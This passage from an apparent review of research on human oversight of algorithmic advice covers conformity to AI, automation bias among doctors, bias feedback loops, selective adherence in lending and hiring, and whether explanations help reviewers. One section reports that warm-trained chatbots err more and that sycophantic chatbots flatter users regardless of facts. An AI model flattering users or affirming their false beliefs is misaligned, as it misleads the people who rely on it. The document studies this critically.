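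Venerina and colleagues also report that the AI with reasons swayed people about as much as the human group did, and that the bare AI swayed them less. Average scores on their index, where lower means more conformity, were 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the bare AI. With around 40 people in each group, the true gap between the first two could be zero or almost as large as the gap between the human group and the bare AI.

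The index has a worse problem. The paper defines it as the distance from the control group's answers and treats a small distance as conformity. But the researchers chose the group's and the AI's answers to oppose the control group's, so a small distance should mean that people kept their own view. Unless the paper misdescribes the index, the ranking may be reversed. The comparison of spoken and written answers is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the index. It shows that participants weren't hiding their views from the machine, but it can't show how much the machine changed those views.

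### Harder tasks and panels of machines

If people follow machines mainly because machines seem knowledgeable, they should follow them most when they are unsure. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) tested this in three online experiments with 1,500 people in total. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. The advice was labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people, and was otherwise the same.

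In the first experiment the advice was always the true number, and people gave it about 0.11 more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Harder photographs widened this gap by 0.04 in the first experiment and by 0.038 and 0.037 in the other two. The increase was consistent but small compared with the effect of difficulty itself, which raised the weight people gave to advice by about 0.15 in the first experiment. Logg and colleagues, who named the preference for algorithmic advice "algorithm appreciation", had found no effect of difficulty on it.

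In the third experiment, half the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues call the crowd's advice social influence, but the crowd was 5,000 absent strangers who couldn't reject anyone. The experiments compare two sources of information, and they provide little evidence about whether an algorithm would influence people more than a colleague sitting nearby.

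Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, also found more conformity to machines. Their 354 Korean adults judged pictures, saw four opinions under either ordinary Korean names or the logos of well-known AI services, and then judged again. People moved further towards the opinions with AI logos. For someone who moves about halfway, the difference is equivalent to roughly 0.06 in the weight of advice. People who reported more social exclusion conformed less to AI, but exclusion made no difference to how far they conformed to humans. The researchers had expected exclusion to matter more for human opinions because lonely people might conform in order to belong. The result doesn't support the idea that lonely people look to a machine for acceptance, though the study measured exclusion with a questionnaire and can't establish cause and effect.

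Asch's groups were powerful because they were unanimous, and a reviewer may soon see the output of several models side by side. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI models on whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each model was right 70% of the time and gave a short written explanation. People were more accurate with three models than with one, but five brought no further improvement. People relied too much on the models when the models all agreed, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, as a single ally did for Asch's participants. A more human style did not increase conformity on average.

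Following a unanimous panel is sensible if the models' errors are independent. Three models that are each right 70% of the time will then all be right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba's models all learned from the same 500 cases, which makes shared mistakes likely. A loan officer who sees three scores agree has the same problem, and her screen won't show how much data the three models share.

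### Regret and what everyone else does

Even a machine that can't reject anyone may be part of what people at work expect of each other. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. In the story, the employee notices that a manager or colleagues usually consult either a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT. The employee then consults one of the two, and the client dislikes the resulting report. Participants rated their regret on a five-point scale. Combining the versions with a manager and with colleagues, the averages were:

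| What the employee did | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |

Using AI added 1.1 points of regret when everyone else asked the analyst and about 0.65 when everyone else used AI, so a norm in favour of AI reduced the extra regret without removing it. Most of the reduction came from people who used AI, because those who asked the analyst regretted it hardly more when everyone else used AI than when everyone else asked the analyst too. Whether the example came from a manager or from colleagues made no significant difference.

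Earlier experiments by Jonathan Bogard and Suzanne Shu found a stronger effect of norms, enough to turn aversion to algorithms into a preference for them. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the wording of the regret questions or from the higher stakes in the earlier scenarios, some of which were medical.

Their result also seems to contradict Stachowicz and Idzikowska, whose participants regretted following bad advice about equally whether it came from an AI or an expert. In the consulting story, though, the employee could have asked a human and chose not to, which makes it easy to imagine a better outcome. In both studies the researchers told participants which choice to imagine they had made, so the answers show what people expect to regret. If those expectations guide real choices, a new caseworker will copy what her office does with its risk score, at least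 until she has some experience.

### Warm, flattering and confident chatbots

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can sympathise, agree, sound sure of itself and answer back, and any of these could change how far people rely on it or how accurate it is. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested how warmth affects accuracy. They rewrote the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI was using in ChatGPT at the time, on the rewritten conversations and compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

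Training models to sound warm raised their error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also said they were sad, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user expressed an emotion along with a false belief. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable in general. Two models that the researchers trained to sound cold stayed about as accurate as before or became more accurate. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

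The people most likely to tell a chatbot they are upset may therefore get its worst answers. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the models, so their study doesn't show whether users trust warm answers more. Newer models may behave differently.

There is some evidence on how users respond to flattery. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with people or praises them regardless of the facts. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering replies were common across the leading chatbots and made people trust and depend on the chatbot more. They also made people less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict with someone else or to repair it. If a reviewer reveals her first opinion to a chatbot, it may repeat that opinion with extra arguments, and she may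 count this as a second opinion. Measured by the weight of advice, she wouldn't move at all, because the advice would match her own estimate, but she would feel surer of it.

A chatbot's emotional display can also push people away from their own opinion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anger Speaks Louder?*, had 147 people decide moral dilemmas and then read a chatbot's argument for the opposite choice. Some read it in a plain speech balloon, and others read the same text in a balloon animated to look angry or sad. With the angry balloon, people's certainty shifted significantly towards the opposite of their first choice. The study measured how sure people were, and the chatbot always disagreed with them, so the result may not apply to ordinary advice. It does show that a change that adds no information can affect how sure people feel.

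*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes doctors accept wrong answers more readily, but found no study that had tested this directly. Doctors can also rely too much on AI that doesn't use such language. The review describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. Each suggestion was just a category on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of scans that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

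### Doctors who received faulty chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

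Doctors who got the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group with faulty recommendations and 90.5% in the other group. Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about 28 points.

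The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect doctors from chatbot errors. It doesn't show how often chatbots make such errors, because the researchers planted them, or whether partly faulty advice is worse than none, because every group had a chatbot. The title attributes the result to automation bias, but the scores don't measure how carefully the doctors checked the advice.

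A larger study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, is consistent with this. Chatbot diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases more accurately but did not improve specialists' performance. The benefit shrank markedly when the chatbot's answers were biased.

In 2026 a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so there was an improvement but its size is uncertain. Because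 the traffic light also came from language models, doctors may have shifted their reliance from one model to three others without thinking any harder. The abstract doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure.

### How a small human bias comes back larger

These experiments all concerned a reviewer's decision on the current case. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people to test whether a machine's bias also changes how people judge later cases.

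Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. The model classified new groups of faces as more sad 65% of the time.

The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If 53% of the answers in the training data are "sad" and the pictures give no clue which ones, a model that always answers "sad" will match 53% of them, while a model that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match only 50.2% (0.53² + 0.47²), so training favours always answering "sad". Glickman and Sharot checked this by training a model on random answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", and it answered "sad" every time. When they put the same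 lean into otherwise accurate answers, the model's bias stayed at 3 points.

New participants then judged faces and saw the model's answer after each judgement, with a chance to change their own. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's, became more biased as they went on, rising from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. The researchers ran the same procedure with answers from people in place of the model's. They also swapped the labels, so that some participants thought the model was a person and others thought people's answers came from AI:

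| Source of the answers | Label | Changed their answer when it differed | "More sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant rise |

Whether people changed an answer depended mostly on the label. Both the label and the source affected how much bias they picked up over time, perhaps because a model's errors are more consistent than people's and so easier to learn. This looks like what Deutsch and Gerard called informational influence, because participants carried the bias into judgements they made before seeing any answer, which someone who only wanted to fit in would have no reason to do.

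Another experiment shows that this kind of learning can help as well as harm. Participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that always overstated the share, by 25 percentage points on average, raised their estimates by about 2 points. In a longer follow-up, participants' estimates ended up about 5 points too high. An algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms changed people's judgements about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A reviewer who has picked up a model's bias may therefore not know it, so asking her whether the score affects her may not reveal it.

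The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used system that makes pictures from written descriptions. It produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. A hundred participants chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing such pictures for 1.5 seconds each. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

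Glickman and Sharot call their finding a feedback loop that can snowball, but they tested only one pass, from people to a model and back to other people. They did not train a new model on the more biased answers or test how long the bias lasts. Whether a lender faces the same risk depends on its training data. A model trained on loan officers' past decisions could turn their inconsistent leanings into a firm rule that then influences them. If the model is trained on repayments instead, actual outcomes can correct it, at least for the applicants who got a loan.

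## Prejudice and the selective use of recommendations

A model that scores every group of applicants by the same standard can still lead to unfair decisions if the people who read its scores follow them more readily for some applicants than for others. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow a recommendation when it fits their prejudices or preferences and reject it when it does not. A loan officer might accept a recommendation to refuse a loan without checking it if she distrusts people from the applicant's part of town, but phone for more details if the applicant reminds her of her brother.

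She may not know that she is doing this. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the conclusion someone wants to reach influences how she thinks, and Ziva Kunda's 1990 review is the usual reference. People can't simply believe what they like, because they want to feel that they have reasons. But they look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in evidence that suits them. The officer may treat a risk score as objective data when it agrees with her, but if it doesn't, she remembers that the software has no record of the applicant's new job. Both thoughts are true, which makes the pattern hard for her to notice. Expertise may not help, since *Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, cites evidence that knowledgeable people also favour information that confirms their views.

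Preferring advice that agrees with you can be reasonable. If an officer has good grounds for an estimate of 30%, an algorithm's score of 90% is more likely to contain a mistake than a score of 35%. Detecting prejudice requires comparing how she treats the same score for people from different groups.

### How an even-handed score gives an uneven result

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and its model gives both groups the same spread of scores. In each group, the model recommends refusing 300 people, of whom 40% would default, and lending to the other 700, of whom 10% would default. The loan officers always lend when the model recommends it. They accept 90% of the "refuse" recommendations for group A but only 70% for group B, and they have no extra information about who would repay.

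| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" recommendations | 300 | 300 |
| Applicants refused | 270 | 210 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 162 | 126 |
| Loans made | 730 | 790 |
| Defaults | 82 | 106 |
| Default rate among borrowers | 11.2% | 13.4% |

People in group A are 29% more likely to be refused, although the model treats the groups identically. An audit of the model alone would find nothing wrong. The total number of overrides looks harmless too, because officers depart from the software in only 120 of 2,000 cases, or 6%. The lender would have to count overrides separately for each group to see the problem. Repayment figures could even mislead the lender. Officers approve more risky applicants from the group they favour, so that group has the higher default rate and looks like the worse risk.

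A gap in overrides doesn't prove prejudice. The officers may have learned on the phone that many flagged applicants in group B had found new jobs. If so, the applicants they approved against the model's advice should default less often than the 40% it predicted. In the example they default at exactly 40%, so the officers' overrides added no information. A lender can check this because it sees what happens to the loans its officers make against advice.

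### Risk scores and the race of the defendant

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) showed early on that people can use the same score differently for different groups. In June 2018, in a design similar to Green and Chen's larger experiment on defendants and borrowers, 554 Mechanical Turk workers each judged 25 real defendants, with or without a model's prediction. As in the larger experiment, workers saw each defendant's race, although the model didn't use it. Green and Chen measured the prediction's influence by comparing the average estimates for each defendant between workers who saw it and workers who didn't.

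When the model predicted a lower risk than unaided participants did, people gave its score a weight of about 0.6 for black and white defendants alike. When it predicted a higher risk, the weight was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. The 95% interval for that gap runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so it could be very small. Scores that were higher than people's own estimates raised those estimates by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones, a modest difference.

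Participants also went above the model's prediction more often for black defendants than for white ones (30% of the time against 22%), and below it less often (29% against 37%). But race no longer predicted these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other facts about the case. Participants tended to go higher for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and black defendants in the data had more of these on average. The model had already taken this history into account, so participants were counting it twice. Someone with no feelings about race could make that mistake, and it would still harm black defendants more. Double counting can't fully explain the racial disparities, though, because even after the same kind of adjustment, race predicted how much weight people gave to a score that was higher than the unaided estimate.

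Seeing the score nevertheless made people's predictions more accurate for both groups. It closed about 59% of the accuracy gap between unaided participants and the model for black defendants, and about 60% for white defendants. A risk score can therefore improve predictions for both groups while widening a racial gap.

Participants in this experiment weren't judges, and 80.5% of them were white. Green and Chen cite a finding from Florida that white judges gave black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants who had committed the same crime and had the same score under the state's sentencing formula. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which race, age, marital status and employment predicted when sentences departed from algorithmic advice, and black defendants got longer sentences. The review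 suggests that prejudice against an out-group may be responsible, but judges hear evidence that isn't in the court records researchers use, and some of it may differ between groups. Kentucky is a partial counterexample, since an analysis that Green and Chen cite found that its 2011 law had no effect on racial disparities.

Reviewers can also be selective about which scores they use. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This is not prejudice, but it leaves the caseworker's own view of the family unchecked in the cases where the score doesn't settle the matter, which is where any prejudice would have the most influence.

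### Teachers, police officers and job candidates

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no automation bias. Their test shows that participants did not defer more to a prediction because it was attributed to an algorithm, but it does not show that they checked the prediction properly.

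The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so selective adherence doesn't seem to be limited to algorithmic predictions. If an employer replaces a biased expert with an unbiased model, the people who read its predictions can still apply them in a biased way.

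The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who more closely resemble the people who use such predictions at work, and selective adherence did not appear. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The researchers suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may already have been more careful than the public, or may have guessed what the study was about. The second experiment's result may also have been partly due to chance. One positive and one negative result are weak support for an idea that now appears widely in discussions of human oversight.

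Selten and colleagues tested how Dutch police officers respond to recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and did not follow the system blindly. This is good evidence that people like advice that confirms their judgement, but weaker evidence that such advice changes their decisions, because an officer who follows a recommendation she already agreed with hasn't changed her mind. The study also concerned professional intuition, not stereotypes about a group.

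*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. With no AI, or with an AI that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of all races at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Selective adherence, in which people take only advice that suits their existing leanings, has trouble explaining why participants who showed no racial leaning when they chose alone followed a biased AI so often.

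Stereotypes still seem to have mattered somewhat. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the applications, a timed sorting task that aims to reveal automatic associations, such as between a race and a kind of job. Taking the test increased the chance of selecting candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status by as much as 13%. Selective adherence and over-reliance may both occur, with the first undermining fair recommendations and the second letting biased ones through.

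### Fair and discriminatory advice for professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied both problems with people who hire and lend for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They solved as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which tripled in value, and decided how much of the 300 to give back.

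That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each made twelve choices between two applicants. The human resources professionals were hiring someone to do sums, and the bankers were lending money. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their own pay depended on how a chosen applicant had actually done. About a third worked alone, and another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used all six traits and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI trained without gender or nationality. The professionals knew which kind they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

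The Commission has described the result in two ways that seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a news article from the Joint Research Centre's policy unit, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The unit's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from either AI. The paper shows that both are right, because the professionals were not very likely to follow the advice, whether it was fair or discriminatory. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the rate was about the same for both AIs. They would have reached 55% by following the advice one time in ten and ignoring it otherwise (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%).

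They lost money by this. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the applicants whom the professionals chose with those whom the AI recommended:

| | Chosen | Recommended by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI (repaid per 100 lent) | 109.1 | none |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no AI (sums solved) | 59.1 | none |
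| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without an AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The AI's advantage is probably overstated, though, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals judged. The recommendations would have been less accurate for new applicants.

The advice had only a weak influence, but it changed who benefited. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, it became a preference for men, according to the paper, though the full report is more cautious and finds this reversal mainly among male professionals.

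Preferences based on nationality were harder to change than those based on gender. The generic AI shifted choices against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not change German professionals' preference for Germans. The professionals had rated nationality as somewhat more important than gender beforehand, which may be why a neutral grade did less to change these preferences. The report contradicts itself on whether the generic AI had a larger effect on Germans or Italians.

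Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched them. Their analysis doesn't clearly show this selective adherence. They had asked each professional beforehand which kind of applicant he or she preferred and how much it mattered. Those who preferred women chose more women, and those who preferred Italians chose more Italians, but stated preferences had about the same influence with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

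If people had followed only the advice they welcomed, their preferences should have had a larger effect when they had an AI, because welcome grades would have pushed them further towards the type they favoured and unwelcome grades would have had no effect. The results look more like a constant preference alongside a small response to advice, whether or not people welcomed it. But when advice moves people by only five points, any selective response would be hard to detect.

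### Low opinions, liking for one's own and loyalty

Selective adherence can come from different motives, and only some experiments can distinguish them. A loan officer who has a low opinion of a group wrongly believes its members are riskier than the score indicates. An officer who likes her own group may agree that an applicant's risk is 40% but lend anyway because he is from her home town, which means she accepts a higher risk from him than from other applicants. A third officer may have no view of either group but refuse whomever she thinks the bank would want her to refuse.

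If all the reviewers are German, it is hard to tell a low opinion of Italians from a liking for one's compatriots. Having Germans and Italians judge the same applicants helps separate the two. Suppose all reviewers share a preference for German applicants, g, and also favour their own nationality by h. German reviewers then favour Germans by g + h, and Italian reviewers by g − h. Without an AI, the German professionals favoured Germans, and the Italian professionals showed no significant preference by country. If the Italians really had no preference, then g = h, and about half of the Germans' preference was a liking for their own nationality. This estimate is rough because the Italians may have had a preference too small to detect. The generic AI learned from the applicants' actual results and also favoured Germans, so g may partly reflect a correct guess about who did better rather than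 prejudice. Acting on that guess would still disadvantage individual Italians.

The researchers also measured prejudice separately by asking which gender and which nationality was more honest, more reliable, harder working and better at the job. The average answers were close to neutral, and professionals with a lower opinion of women did not choose significantly fewer of them. Yet professionals were less likely to choose someone from the other country, even when their stated preferences were taken into account. This suggests liking for one's own group more than contempt for others, though people may not admit to contempt in a questionnaire. The other experiments can't distinguish between the two. Changing a teacher's ethnicity shows that ethnicity matters to people, but not whether they thought worse of the minority or better of the majority.

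The evidence on loyalty to the employer comes from follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment. They generally saw it as their job to represent their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The Policy Lab's statement that professionals often put company interests before fairness is based on these interviews, and the researchers chose not to report how many interviewees took each view.

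People's accounts of their own decisions may also be unreliable. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its grades. In Green and Chen's study, however, participants who reported more influence from the score had moved further towards it.

The experiment couldn't test loyalty, because the professionals were choosing for their own pay and not for a company. The bankers had a financial reason to prefer the generic AI, whose recommended borrowers repaid about five units more per 100 lent than the fair AI's. They didn't follow it more than the fair AI, but they hardly followed either one, and no banker saw both. A better test would give loan officers the same files and scores, but tell half of them that the lender wants as few defaults as possible and the other half that it wants equal access to credit for both groups. If the officers' overrides changed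 with the instructions, some of what looks like prejudice in lending records would be obedience to the employer.

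## Whether explanations help people judge the output

A lender worried about how its loan officers use a score may show them the reasons behind it. Researchers call software that gives such reasons explainable AI, or XAI. It might list the parts of an application that raised or lowered the predicted risk, show similar past borrowers, or identify a change that would have led to a different recommendation, such as a loan of $11,000 instead of $15,000.

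Explanations are meant to help a reviewer tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose the software attributes a loan applicant's 50% risk score mainly to two missed payments last spring, but the officer learned on the phone that the applicant's bank had caused both by mistake. The explanation gives her a good reason to trust the score less, which the score alone would not have done.

The same reasons could also just make the score more convincing. An officer might see five factors, decide that the software has been thorough, and accept its figure without checking any of them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, quotes an earlier study which concluded that people take explanations as "a general signal of competence" and don't evaluate the content of each one. In that study, people coped best with the AI's wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted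 least. Asking reviewers whether they find explanations helpful is therefore a poor way to measure whether explanations help them judge the output.

### How to tell judgement from persuasion

Counting correct decisions isn't enough either. If the loan officer gets 100 recommendations and 75 are right, she decides correctly when she follows one of those 75 or rejects one of the other 25.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Right decisions out of 100 |
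|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 60% | 62.5 |
| An explanation that persuades her | 80% | 70% | 67.5 |
| An explanation that helps her judge | 80% | 50% | 72.5 |

The persuasive explanation made her follow both right and wrong recommendations more often, which helps because the software is usually right. But it can never get her past the 75 right decisions she would make by following every recommendation. It also makes her decisions worse wherever the software is weak. If the recommendations are right for only 40 in 100 self-employed applicants, the explanation lowers her right decisions in that group from 52 to 50.

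An explanation improves judgement only if it raises reliance on right advice more than on wrong advice. To test this, researchers have to include some wrong advice in the experiment and report reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

*Humans in XAI* (Lammert, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of a system that helped clinicians with diagnoses. Fuller explanations increased users' trust in the system, but also their tendency to over-rely on it. The paper also cites work by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to follow advice that fitted their existing beliefs. A list of reasons could likewise make an officer who already distrusts people from the applicant's part of town more likely to follow advice that fits that distrust.

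In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in a set of experiments that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and report a similar test with a newer system. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant looked at 16 real listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice based on the photographs and specifications. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

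Half the participants also read a short explanation, in which the model argued for its answer. Cutting across that, half saw two further verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. The table therefore divides the same 240 people in two ways:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
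| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions by about three percentage points. With explanations, people followed right advice 4.7 points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. The difference between those increases could easily be chance (p = 0.39), and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong. The experiment can't rule out a modest improvement, since each person saw only four wrong recommendations.

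The separate verdicts more clearly persuaded people without helping them judge the advice. They made people follow right and wrong advice more often by similar amounts, but only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. The researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed, so agreement, which is generally a sensible reason to trust advice, did not make it more reliable here. Seeing the two verdicts conflict did not change people's decisions.

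Participants would have made more correct decisions if they had always followed the model's advice. Even those who got both the explanation and the separate verdicts were right in 66.9% of cases, while the model was right in 75%.

### The size of the average benefit

The newest meta-analysis, Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people chose between two answers. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. Compared with AI advice alone, the explanation added only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16, from 7,706 people). In the used-car experiment, where the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, 0.09 would amount to about one more right answer per hundred.

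Even that may be an overestimate. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias from flaws in its design or reporting. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where the effect was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07, and its interval included zero.

Haag measured accuracy, not how often people followed right and wrong advice. Where the AI is more accurate than its users, persuading them to follow it more often will alone produce a small gain, so the remaining benefit does not necessarily mean that people judged the advice better. The average could also hide settings where explanations help a lot. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed influential features, showed similar cases or described what would have changed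 the answer. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task may matter more, but few of the studies looked at that.

### Explanations that people can check

Haag left out explanations that language models write in ordinary prose, unless a study also used one of those three types. Evidence on written explanations is mixed, and their effect seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies that used visual puzzles and logic questions from the American law school admission test. People performed best with a language model's written explanations on the logic questions, but not on the puzzles.

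One plausible reason is that a reader can check a logical argument line by line and find the step that fails. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance depended less on having an explanation than on being able to verify the claim themselves. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review, includes evidence compatible with this idea. It cites a finding that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike, but also a cost-benefit study that found cases where explanations reduced over-reliance. A reviewer has some motive to check the reasons if doing so takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

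The loan officer can phone to find out whether the applicant really missed two payments, but nothing on the screen lets her check whether two missed payments justify a risk of 50%. This kind of explanation can expose a wrong input but not a wrong model, which may be why lists of influential features have done so little to help people judge the output. Such a list did seem to help people rely on the model at the right times in Green and Chen's 2019 loan task, but that was one success in ten combinations and could be due to chance.

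Two other experiments found some benefit from explanations. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* used a personnel selection task, with heatmaps showing which parts of the material influenced the AI. The heatmaps made people rely more on right advice but not on wrong advice. However, the effect was too small to improve performance overall, and explanations did not offset the harm done by wrong advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training who read radiology reports with AI help made more accurate decisions when they saw an explanation.

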